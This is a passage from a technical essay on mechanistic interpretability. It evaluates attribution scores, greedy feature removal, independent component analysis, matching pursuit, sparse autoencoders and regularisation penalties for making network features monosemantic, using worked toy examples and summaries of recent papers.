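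The gradient estimates were less reliable for ranking. Guo and colleagues also added multiples of a latent's direction to the activations and checked whether each score ranked the latent with the largest effect first. When the step was the size of the latent's maximum activation, the gradient estimate did so in 16 of 28 cases and the probe did so in 1. At five times that size, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for most latents.

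First-order estimates do much worse for some larger components. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching with measured patching effects on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who received an object. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.006. It rose to 0.956 when they replaced the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for distributing the output back over earlier layers. The correlation for attribution patching also varies between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), it was 0.946 for one robot-control model and 0.089 for another.

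Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinear computation after the patched component. Correcting for the curvature of the neuron's own activation function increased the errors to above 750 per cent. Adding the second-order term for the whole downstream network, in five small steps, reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. So gradients can narrow down the candidates, but the loop should directly measure how much removing each of the last few harms the network.

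### Finding the smallest effect

In most of these comparisons, a score does well if it finds components with large effects. The masking loop has to pick the component with the smallest effect, and small effects are hard to tell apart from noise.

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, measured how ablating feed-forward neurons changed a 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss on its own reasoning text. The median effect of ablating a single neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the 0.0001 that rounding-sized changes could produce. Mishra also ranked the neurons separately on two halves of the data. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100.

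The single-neuron effects didn't add up to the group effects. Ablating 100 neurons together raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, although the individual effects summed to a decrease in all 50. A loop that used these scores to pick neurons one at a time would choose almost at random among those with small effects, and removing them all could still damage the model.

These results come from one preprint and a small model, and some of the noise is numerical because the model ran at reduced precision. Features may be easier to measure than neurons, because one feature can involve many neurons. Still, anyone running a feature-level loop would have to show that its ranking is repeatable, for instance by scoring the features on two halves of the data as Mishra did. If several features tie within the noise, treating them as a group would be safer than picking one.

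### Redundant features and the order of removal

Scoring features separately can mislead even when each score is exact. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) notes that two weights with small individual scores may have a large joint effect. The effect is mild in the quadratic model, where removing features 3 and 4 together raises the loss by 1.56, while the increases from removing each one alone add up to 1.39.

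Redundant features show the problem more clearly. The quadratic model excludes them because its inputs are independent. Suppose a linear network is trained to predict 3a + c, where a and c are independent with variance 1. Its inputs are two identical copies of a and one copy of c, and training has put a weight of 1.5 on each copy of a and 1 on c. We calculated the rise in squared error for each removal.

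| Removed | Rise in loss without retraining | Rise in loss with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of a | 2.25 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| Both copies of a | 9 | 9 |

Optimal brain damage gives the same scores for single features as the column without retraining, because the loss is exactly quadratic in the weights. Its scores for the two copies add up to 4.5, half the actual increase in loss from removing both. With retraining, removing either copy alone does not increase the loss, because the network can switch to the other one.

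Suppose we want to keep only one of the three features. If we score them once, with retraining, and remove the two with the lowest scores, we remove both copies of a and the loss is 9. A greedy loop instead removes the feature with the lowest score and then scores the rest again. It first removes one copy of a, which doesn't raise the loss. Removing the other copy would now raise the loss by 9, while removing c would raise it by 1, so the loop removes c and ends with a loss of 1. Both proposed procedures search again after every round, and this example shows why they should.

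Searching again doesn't always find the best set, because a greedy loop can't undo an earlier removal. Suppose the target is a + b, and the network's three features are a, b and a noisy copy of their sum. Let a and b be independent with a variance of 1, and let the noise have a variance of 0.1. Removing the noisy sum doesn't raise the loss while a and b are both available, whereas removing a or b raises it by 0.09. The loop therefore removes the sum, and its next removal raises the loss by 1. Removing a and b instead would have left a loss of about 0.10.

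Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, measured how much the order of removal matters in real language models. They removed groups of layers, which are far larger than features but few enough to try every combination. They evaluated about 53,000 pruned versions across four models, so they could compare each selection method with the true optimum. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

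Scoring each group once and removing the four with the lowest scores gave a perplexity 33 per cent above the optimum on Qwen3-1.7B and 581 per cent above it on Gemma-3-4B. The low-scoring groups tended to be close together, and removing two nearby groups raised perplexity by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. SLEB, a greedy method that re-evaluates the pruned model after each removal, found the optimum in 13 of 20 settings.

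Su and colleagues also repeated the search with a simple repair, replacing each run of removed layers with a linear map fitted to the original activations. The repair changed which layers were best to remove. On Qwen3-1.7B with four groups removed, the best choice without repair had a perplexity of 73.4, or 50.3 when repaired afterwards. Applying the repair during the search led to a different choice, with a perplexity of 41.7. A greedy search that repaired every candidate before scoring it found the best choice with repair at every setting on both Qwen models and came within 3.4 per cent of it on the other two models.

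A linear map is a much weaker repair than further training, so the figures may not apply to the masking loop. They still support scoring candidates, or at least a shortlist of them, after the same kind of retraining that the loop will use. Doing this did not change the choice in the four-feature example, but that example has no redundant features or measurement noise.

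## Finding a feature that nobody has labelled

The scores in the previous section can only rank features we already know. In an image classifier, nobody knows in advance which combinations of input pixels the network treats as features. The commenter proposed using an optimiser to search for the weighted sum of pixels that scores worst.

### The search as an optimisation problem

A candidate feature is a list of weights u, one for each input, and its strength on an input x is the weighted sum u · x. If S(u) is the candidate's score, each round of the masking procedure has to solve

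minimise S(u) over all u for which u · x has a variance of 1

The flattening procedure would maximise the curvature instead. The variance condition is needed because doubling u can change the score without changing the direction. The network's weights, the data and the loss must also stay fixed during the search, since otherwise different candidates would be scored on different networks. If S is the removal cost, every trial retraining must start from the same weights.

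Capacity seems to require a full list of features after all, because the denominator of C_i sums over all of them. For uncorrelated inputs with a variance of 1, however, any complete set of perpendicular directions gives the same sum. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the embedding vectors of the inputs. The candidate's embedding vector is w = Wu, and its capacity is

C(u) = (w · w)² / |Wᵀw|²

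where Wᵀw is the list of inner products of w with every column. Rotating the inputs doesn't change the length of this list, so we can calculate the capacity of a candidate without knowing the other features. If the inputs are correlated, a linear change of coordinates known as whitening makes them uncorrelated first.

### Mixtures that score better than any feature

The respondent worries about mixtures because the marginal return is not linear in the embedding vector, so a mixture's score may be higher or lower than the scores of all its ingredients.

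Two features whose embeddings are unit vectors at 60 degrees to each other show the problem. In the quadratic model, a feature's marginal return is 2(n/C)², where n is the squared length of its embedding vector. We calculated this for both features and for their sum and difference, which we divided by √2 to keep the variance at 1.

| Candidate | n | Capacity | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.125 |
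| Feature 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.125 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A search for the lowest marginal return would choose the difference, and a search for the highest would choose the sum. Both mixtures also have a capacity of 1, so they appear perfectly separate even though the real features overlap. In general, this score takes its extreme values at eigenvectors of WᵀW, which depend only on the geometry of the embedding and usually mix several features.

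Scherlis and colleagues derived the formula for independent features, but the sum and difference of two independent features are usually dependent. The values for the mixtures are therefore what an optimiser would get by applying the formula unchanged, not true marginal returns.

At the optimum of the quadratic model, the same formula cannot distinguish features from mixtures of them. The embedding vectors of the shared features are spread evenly over the layer's dimensions, and n/C equals r for every direction to which the layer responds. In the four-feature example, the four features and every mixture of them to which the layer responds have the same marginal return, 2.51.

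The removal cost fails in a different way. In a layer with two neurons and four inputs, W maps a two-dimensional set of input directions to zero. Masking any of these directions leaves the loss unchanged, so a search for the lowest removal cost will choose one of them. In the four-feature example, all of these directions are mixtures of features. After two rounds, only two input directions would remain, each with a capacity of 1, and the loop would stop. The loss would still be 2.60, and the network would be as polysemantic as before. The same can happen in any first layer with fewer neurons than inputs.

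### Telling features from mixtures by their kurtosis

In these examples, a search that uses only the weights cannot distinguish a feature from a mixture of features, but the distribution of the inputs can help. A sum of many independent quantities is closer to a normal distribution than its parts, so a mixture should look more normal than a single feature.

The quadratic model already uses kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. An equal mix of m independent features, each with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis k, is their sum divided by √m. The mix also has mean 0 and variance 1, so its kurtosis is its average fourth power. The individual features contribute k/m to this average and pairs of features contribute 3(m − 1)/m, which add up to 3 + (k − 3)/m. The excess kurtosis is therefore (k − 3)/m. With k = 9, it is 6 for a single feature, 3 for a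 mix of two and 0.6 for a mix of ten.

For unequal weights u_i and different kurtoses k_i, the excess kurtosis is Σ u_i⁴(k_i − 3). Miettinen, Taskinen and colleagues (2014) state the resulting theorem in *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis*: if at most one feature has an excess kurtosis of zero, the direction with the largest absolute excess kurtosis is a single feature.

If every feature has a kurtosis of 3, every direction has an excess kurtosis of zero, so the search cannot tell features from other directions. Other statistics might still separate features that happen to have a kurtosis of 3 but are not normally distributed. No statistic of the inputs can separate normally distributed features, because rotating independent normal variables gives independent normal variables again. In the quadratic model, features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, so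 a kurtosis search of the inputs could find the features that do.

This advantage only partly carries over to capacity scores. The marginal return at the optimum doesn't depend on a candidate's kurtosis, but the curvature does. We can apply the curvature formula for shared features to a mixture by inserting the mixture's kurtosis and the average of its ingredients' importance weights, weighted by u_i². If all features have the same kurtosis, and it is above 3, the candidate with the highest curvature is the real feature with the lowest importance weight.

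When the features have different kurtoses, a mixture can again have the highest curvature. In the earlier example, features A and B had kurtoses of 9 and 180 and curvatures of 20.4 and 22.4. An equal mix of the two has an excess kurtosis of 45.75 and an importance weight of 1.1, for which the formula gives a curvature of 23.7. This again applies the formula beyond independent features, but the result suggests that maximising curvature does not reliably avoid mixtures.

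Kurtosis is also a weak signal when there are many features. If 1,000 features each have a kurtosis of 9, a random direction through them has an average excess kurtosis of only about 0.018. For data close to normal, the variance of the kurtosis estimate is about 24 divided by the number of samples, according to Miettinen and colleagues. By our calculation, it takes about 74,000 samples to bring the standard error down to 0.018, and an optimiser starting from a random direction needs at least that many to find which way to move.

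### Extracting one independent component at a time

Independent component analysis recovers independent signals from linear mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. The deflation version of the FastICA algorithm closely resembles the proposed loop, because it finds one component, removes it and searches again.

The algorithm first whitens the data, which makes the components' directions perpendicular. It then picks a unit vector u and repeatedly replaces it with the average of x(u · x)³ minus 3u, rescaled to length 1. If u mixes independent components with weights u_i, each step replaces u_i with (k_i − 3)u_i³ before rescaling, where k_i is the component's kurtosis. With two components of equal kurtosis, weights of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.92 and 0.39 after one step, 0.997 and 0.07 after two, and almost exactly 1 and 0 after three. The algorithm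 then subtracts this component from the data and searches the perpendicular directions for the next one.

An error in the first direction affects all later ones, because they have to be perpendicular to the estimate rather than the true direction. In two dimensions, a 5-degree error in the first component causes a 5-degree error in the second. *Of 'Cocktail Parties' and Exoplanets* (2011) reports that these errors accumulate and can significantly impair the weaker components. However, *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (2023) shows that, in a version that subtracts each estimated component from a table of fourth moments, the error in the remaining table stays within the same kind of bound as the error in the original.

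The order of extraction matters too. Every component with a kurtosis above 3 is a local maximum of kurtosis, so the algorithm may stop at any of them. *Of 'Cocktail Parties' and Exoplanets* says that components are extracted in order of decreasing non-normality, but *Independent Component Analysis for Compositional Data* (2020) notes that the order depends heavily on the starting vector and affects accuracy. *The squared symmetric FastICA estimator* (2015) describes a remedy called reloaded FastICA, which makes a preliminary estimate of all components and uses it to choose the order. Symmetric FastICA needs no order because it estimates all components together. Miettinen and colleagues found that symmetric FastICA and JADE, another joint method, were more accurate than their competitors in most cases.

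All these methods assume no more components than dimensions. They could therefore search for features in the inputs, but not in a layer that stores features in superposition. For example, suppose a two-dimensional layer represents three features, each with kurtosis k, in directions 120 degrees apart. By our calculation, the excess kurtosis is (k − 3)/2 in every direction of the plane, so a kurtosis search could not find any of the three. If the features are sparse, though, most non-zero activations lie on three lines, one per feature, and methods based on sparsity use this structure.

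### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit is a greedy method that breaks a single activation vector into a few directions from a list called a dictionary. At each step, the algorithm finds the direction in the dictionary that has the largest inner product with the residual, the part of the vector not yet accounted for. It records that product as the direction's strength and subtracts the direction, scaled by that strength, from the residual.

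Suppose two directions in the dictionary are 60 degrees apart and the activation contains the first with strength 2 and the second with strength 1. The activation's inner products with them are 2.5 and 2, so the first step picks the first direction with a strength of 2.5. This is 0.5 too high because it includes part of the second direction's contribution. The next step gives the second direction a strength of 0.75. The two steps explain 97 per cent of the squared length of the activation, although both strengths are 25 per cent off. Classical matching pursuit also allows negative steps and would gradually correct these errors. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates all strengths after each pick and would get both right after the second step.

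Matching pursuit needs an existing dictionary, so by itself it doesn't discover features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) built its steps into the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, so that training also learns the dictionary. The paper compared the result with four standard autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 directions in the dictionary, the matching-pursuit version reconstructed the images better at every level of sparsity tested. The first directions it selected for an image tended to look like whole digits, while later ones added pen strokes. The directions in its dictionary overlapped more strongly than those in the other dictionaries, but the ones it used for any one image overlapped less.

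A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested whether these autoencoders recover known features. Its artificial data contained 20 features in a two-level tree, with eleven parents, three of which had three children each. Two standard designs turned the children's directions towards those of their parents. The Matryoshka autoencoder kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. Only the matching-pursuit version recovered both kinds of structure, but it too failed when features on the same level overlapped strongly. The paper acknowledges that greedy selection is not guaranteed to find the best overall combination.

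Matching pursuit did worse on a larger artificial benchmark. Shi and colleagues report a test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and dictionaries of 4,096 directions. The matching-pursuit encoders reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly, because they used interference between features to improve the reconstruction. When a dictionary is too small for all the features, optimising for reconstruction may favour directions that mix several features.

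Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, also improves on a single linear readout through repeated refinement, using an autoencoder called IHT-SAE. Vompa proves that for any one fixed set of k active features out of m, a linear readout works with high probability given a number of dimensions proportional to k log m. A guarantee for all possible sets at once needs a number of dimensions that grows with k². However, Shi and colleagues point out that reading feature strengths from known directions is a separate problem from identifying those directions.

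### Recovering directions by querying the network

A search could also choose its own inputs and observe how the network responds. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proves that this can identify all the relevant directions, even when there are more of them than dimensions. The function must have the form

f(x) = Σ_i σ_i(v_i · x)

where each v_i is a feature direction and σ_i describes how the output responds to that feature.

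Liu's algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves. A function that varies only along v_i consists of waves that run in that direction, so it occupies a single line in the space of waves. A sum of n such functions occupies n lines. The algorithm measures how much of the function lies in a region of this space, discards regions that contain almost nothing and searches the others more finely until it finds the lines.

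The directions must differ by a minimum angle, the steepness of the response functions must be limited, and the query answers may contain only small errors. The algorithm then finds every direction with a clearly nonlinear response, up to its sign, and the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, the dimension and the required accuracy. It cannot identify linear responses, because a sum of linear functions is a linear function with a single direction.

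The quadratic model shows why the limit on steepness matters. The square function gets steeper without end, so the theorem doesn't apply, and queries cannot identify the features. For instance, x_1² + x_2² = ½[(x_1 + x_2)² + (x_1 − x_2)²] for every input, so a network that computes x_1² + x_2² gives the same outputs whether we regard its features as x_1 and x_2 or as x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2.

Even when the theorem applies, Liu's algorithm may not recover individual features. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons has exactly the required form, but the directions v_i are then the input weights of its neurons. The algorithm would therefore recover the polysemantic neurons themselves, which we could already read from the weights. To separate the features inside a neuron, we would need a function that is a sum of responses to individual features, and a trained network may not contain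 one.

### Sparse autoencoders as a list of candidates

Each round could score a ready-made list of directions instead of searching a continuous space. Sparse autoencoders provide such lists, since each latent has its own direction. Researchers have already published large collections of autoencoders. Shi and colleagues mention one with more than 400, covering all layers of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They also mention a single autoencoder for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active.

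These lists are incomplete. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, and a feature in the unexplained part would never become a candidate. Researchers also choose the number of latents, so that number is not a count of the network's features.

A latent can also fail to correspond to one feature. In absorption, a specific latent partly replaces a general one. Suppose a model represents "begins with s" and "is the word snake" as separate features. Reconstructing both on the word "snake" takes two active latents, or only one if the snake latent's direction also includes the first-letter feature. Training for sparsity favours using one, so the first-letter latent does not activate on "snake". Masking that latent would leave the first-letter feature intact on that word, and the loop would wrongly record the feature as removed.

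The Matryoshka design counters absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest. According to Shi and colleagues, this reduced a measure of first-letter absorption in Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05, but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. Larger dictionaries made absorption worse in every other design in the same benchmark.

In splitting, several latents represent narrower versions of one feature. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one autoencoder used 593 latents for a group around a single high-variance direction, while another that also had to preserve the model's output used two. Splitting would mislead the masking loop in the same way as redundant features, because removing one fragment has little effect while the others remain.

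### Good scores on networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often judge latents by automated interpretability scores. A language model writes a description of a latent from examples that activate it, and another run of the model uses the description to predict where the latent is active. A high score means a short description fits the latent well, which is close to what we mean by monosemantic.

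In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored them for interpretability. In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, particularly for the larger models. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, and the scores fell to near chance.

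In the random networks, most latents were active on one or a few specific tokens (words or parts of words). In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A latent that responds to only one token is monosemantic in a sense, so its high score is justified, but the score doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

Random directions can also score well on a trained network. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an autoencoder at their random starting values, or allowed its directions to move only slightly, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

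### Checking that a direction is one feature

The most direct test is to plant known features in artificial data and see whether a method finds them. This would also settle the respondent's worry about mixtures, since anyone could run the search on a toy network and compare its results with the true features. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the direction found and the true one, which is 1 if they coincide. An equal mix of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects it. The same threshold accepts a mix with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, so a strict test of monosemanticity needs a higher threshold.

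Experiments with planted features show that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well while missing most of the features. In another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, the data contained 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and the autoencoders had 3,200 latents. Two designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but learned a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, 7 to 9 per cent met this threshold, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The outcome depends strongly on the autoencoder's design. Another type recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally frequent. These figures don't establish the recovery rate in a real network, whose features may be correlated or hierarchical.

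Comparing a real network with one that has random weights shows how much of a score comes from training. Board games are a useful intermediate case because the state of the board is known. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders on a trained chess model reconstructed board properties with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a model with random weights. The trained model's score at an early layer was still misleading, because it fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when the test excluded pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess. A comparable test for language would have to exclude properties predictable from single words.

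Scores for monosemanticity also need checking against each other. An audit by Chanin, summarised by Shi and colleagues, applied a common disentanglement score to an ideal dictionary that contained a quarter of the planted features and measured their strengths exactly. The score ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. A single measurement of the automated interpretability score was too noisy to choose reliably between autoencoders.

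We can test a candidate feature by changing it and checking whether this has the expected effect, but some of these interventions reveal more than others. One benchmark tests whether edits can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. Autoencoders with largely random directions did as well on it (0.73) as trained ones (0.72). They did much worse than trained ones on a task that required changing GPT-2's answer about who received an object with only a few edits. Limiting the number of edits makes the test stricter because many imprecise directions can no longer add up to the right effect.

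A latent with a correct direction may still be unusable. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal in which 22 learned directions matched planted features with a cosine above 0.9. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the corresponding latents never activated when their feature was present, and in degraded autoencoders up to 17 failed in this way. Masking an inactive latent changes nothing, so the loop has to check when each candidate latent is active as well as where its direction points.

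## Flattening one feature's returns by regularisation

The proposal does not specify the form of the flattening penalty, so we tried two on the four-feature example, using the loss formula of Scherlis and colleagues. The four features share two dimensions. The procedure would start with feature 4, which has the highest curvature (10.54).

### A penalty that changes only the slope

Let C be the capacity of feature 4 and C₀ its current value, 0.143. A simple penalty is

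−(κ/2)(C − C₀)²

where κ sets the strength. The penalty has a slope of zero at C₀, so feature 4 keeps its marginal return of 2.51 there, the same as the other three features, and the current allocation still balances. Only the curvature changes, from 10.54 to 10.54 − κ. At κ = 10.54, the return curve is flat at the current capacity.

A flat curve doesn't end the sharing, because any capacity that feature 4 gains comes from its partners, whose returns still diminish. Suppose feature 4 gains a small amount ε, of which partner j gives up ε_j. The first-order effects cancel. To second order, the partners' part of the loss rises by the sum of ½h_jε_j², where h_j is the curvature of partner j. Training keeps this rise as small as possible by taking more from partners with low curvature, in proportion to 1/h_j. The rise is then ½ε² / Σ_j(1/h_j), and the regularised loss changes by

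½ε² · [h_4 − κ + 1 / Σ_j(1/h_j)]

The same formula applies if feature 4 loses capacity. As long as the bracket is positive, a shift in either direction raises the loss and the features stay shared. Sharing becomes unstable only when the regularised curvature, h_4 − κ, falls below −1 / Σ_j(1/h_j).

The partners' curvatures are 4.21, 5.27 and 7.02, and their reciprocals add up to 0.569. For feature 4 to stop sharing dimensions, its regularised curvature therefore has to fall below −1.76, which requires κ to exceed 12.29. When κ is between 10.54 and 12.29, feature 4 has increasing returns at its current capacity but still shares dimensions.

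This margin shrinks as the number of partners grows. With one partner, it equals that partner's curvature. If 400 equally important features share dimensions, it is 1/399 of one feature's curvature, so in a large layer a penalty that makes the curve flat is already close to the threshold.

### Beyond the threshold

The table shows the capacities at which feature 4 can settle. These are the local optima of the regularised loss once the other three features have adjusted.

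| κ | Return curve of feature 4 at its original capacity | Capacities at which feature 4 can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | falling | 0.143 |
| 10.54 | flat | 0.143 or 1 |
| 15 | rising | 0.075 or 1 |
| 20 | rising | 0 or 1 |

When κ is above 12.29, a small disturbance decides the outcome. If feature 4 gains a little capacity, it keeps gaining until it has a full dimension. The other three features then share the remaining dimension, with capacities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The loss on the original target rises from 2.60 to 4.91, compared with 4.16 at the end of the masking run, and only feature 4, the least important, is separate. If feature 4 loses a little capacity instead, its capacity settles at a lower value and it still shares dimensions with other features. Feature 4 disappears only when κ reaches 19.9.

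The penalty favours the wrong outcome, a full dimension for the feature, because it lowers the loss more the further C moves from C₀, and a full dimension is six times as far from C₀ as zero is. When κ is 6.27 or higher, the regularised loss is lower with feature 4 at full capacity than at its original capacity, although training would have to cross a barrier to reach full capacity.

A more elaborate penalty could flatten the curve so that feature 4 has the same marginal return at every capacity. The partners' common marginal return is 2.28 when feature 4 has no capacity and 5.12 when feature 4 has a full dimension, so feature 4 drops out if its constant return is below 2.28 and gets a full dimension if it is above 5.12. At any level in between, including the original 2.51, it continues to share with its partners.

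Flattening alone therefore doesn't separate the features. The penalty also has to make returns increase steeply enough, or change their level.

### Penalising intermediate capacities

The penalty μC(1 − C), where μ sets the strength, does both. It is zero at capacities of 0 and 1 and positive in between. Below a capacity of 1/2, it lowers the marginal return by μ(1 − 2C).

The capacity of feature 4 shrinks from 0.143 to 0.086 at μ = 1 and 0.035 at μ = 2. From about μ = 2.84, dropping the feature is a local optimum. This threshold is the difference between feature 4's marginal return at zero capacity, 5.12, and the partners' return in that state, 2.28. With feature 4 dropped, the loss on the original target is 2.77, the same as after the first round of masking. Giving it a full dimension would result in a loss of 4.91. The penalty is zero in both cases, so it doesn't distort the comparison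 between them.

The penalty must stay in the loss after the first round and also become stronger. In the second round, removing feature 3 takes a μ of 10.24. Features 1 and 2 then have a dimension each, and the marginal return of feature 2 falls to 1.28. To keep feature 4 out, the μ on feature 4 must now be at least 5.12 − 1.28 = 3.84. The run ends with a loss of 4.16, the same as with masking.

In a real network, the penalty would need an estimate of C that gradient descent can optimise. An error in the feature's direction would make the penalty act on a mixture of features.

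### Choosing a more monosemantic minimum

The closest evidence comes from experiments that change training in other ways, because there are no published runs of the flattening procedure. Most of these experiments start from random weights, so they show which solutions a network can reach, but not whether a penalty can move a trained network from one solution to another.

In their main experiment, Jermyn and colleagues trained a toy network to recover 512 sparse features that a fixed random projection had compressed into 64 input dimensions. About eight features are active at a time. The input passes through a layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024 of them, and a linear layer then estimates the strength of each feature. To test a neuron, they activated one feature at a time and added up the neuron's responses. They called the neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9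 per cent of the total.

Changing only the learning rate, the size of the training steps, produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. Low rates left many neurons polysemantic, but at the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its input, and a negative one keeps the neuron inactive unless the input is strong, which filters out interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases around −1. At first no neuron was active, so the loss had no gradient. Weight decay gradually pulled the biases towards zero until neurons became active, and the group switched it off for the second half of training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning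 rate tested, with a loss comparable to that of ordinary training. Sixty-five polysemantic neurons remained, one more than the number of input dimensions.

L1 regularisation, a conventional penalty, adds the absolute values of the activations to the loss, which favours solutions with few active neurons. At its best setting, it led to about as many monosemantic neurons as the negative biases did. A stronger penalty harmed performance on the task, and a weaker one left more neurons polysemantic.

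These networks had twice as many neurons as features, so features didn't have to share neurons. When Jermyn and colleagues varied the width, the more monosemantic networks, which had negative biases, had slightly higher loss than those with ordinary biases at 256 to 512 neurons, and slightly lower loss above 512. At 128 neurons or fewer, the losses were indistinguishable.

The method's success also depended on the task and the data. When the network had to calculate absolute values, the group had to slow the weight decay as well as use negative biases. When features were so frequent that a typical input contained about twice as many active features as dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

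Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that the monosemantic and polysemantic solutions lie in separate basins, regions of weight space from which training leads to different minima. In most runs, the number of monosemantic neurons stops changing soon after the loss levels off, whereas they would expect that number to drift if a path of equal loss connected the solutions. They didn't test for such a path directly. If the basins are separate, fine-tuning with a weak penalty would leave a polysemantic network polysemantic, much as the four features stay shared until κ passes 12.29.

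### Why sparse activations are not enough

Researchers at Anthropic tried for some time to train language models without superposition by making their activations sparse. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Monosemanticity* why they gave up. They report that allowing only one neuron to be active at a time eliminated superposition, but that even then individual neurons responded to several features.

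They illustrate the reason with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time, and each predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word with certainty and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three words. Its average cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss because it halves the number of possible words on every input.

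The result depends on the loss function. Using the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer instead gives 0.5 in both cases. Bricken and colleagues likewise note that squared error may make the two solutions equally good, or favour the monosemantic one for some distributions of importance. Both the quadratic model and the networks of Jermyn and colleagues use squared error, so their results may be too optimistic for language models.

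A capacity penalty would at least detect this kind of mixing. Features A and B write the same vector into the layer, so each has a capacity of 1/2, whereas a penalty on the number of active neurons stays low when one neuron represents both. Separating them would still raise the cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.82. Bricken and colleagues' argument therefore concerns the higher loss that comes with monosemantic neurons as well as how to obtain them, and a better penalty would not remove that increase.

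Sparse regularisation can even create polysemantic neurons, as *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes, citing work on accidental collisions at initialisation.

### Sparse weights

Another approach is to restrict the connections between neurons, since a neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while keeping most weights at exactly zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each location to be non-zero.

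They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and connections) that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same training loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One of its neurons detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones.

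This didn't make every unit monosemantic. Only some units in the string-closing circuit had the same meaning across all the training data. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition within small groups of units may be fundamentally advantageous, or that much wider models would remove it.

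For the same capability, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones. With the total number of parameters fixed, sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved in both interpretability and capability, but the group struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

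Gao and colleagues also applied their method to an already trained dense model. They left it unchanged and trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed a single channel of the sparse model so that a double quotation mark looked like a single one, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridges provide a more readable substitute for the dense model, but the dense model's own neurons remain as polysemantic as before.

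### Topographic training

A penalty can reorganise a network without making its neurons more selective. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) arranged the units of an image classifier on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbouring units. They trained three networks on 100 classes of images at each of three penalty strengths.

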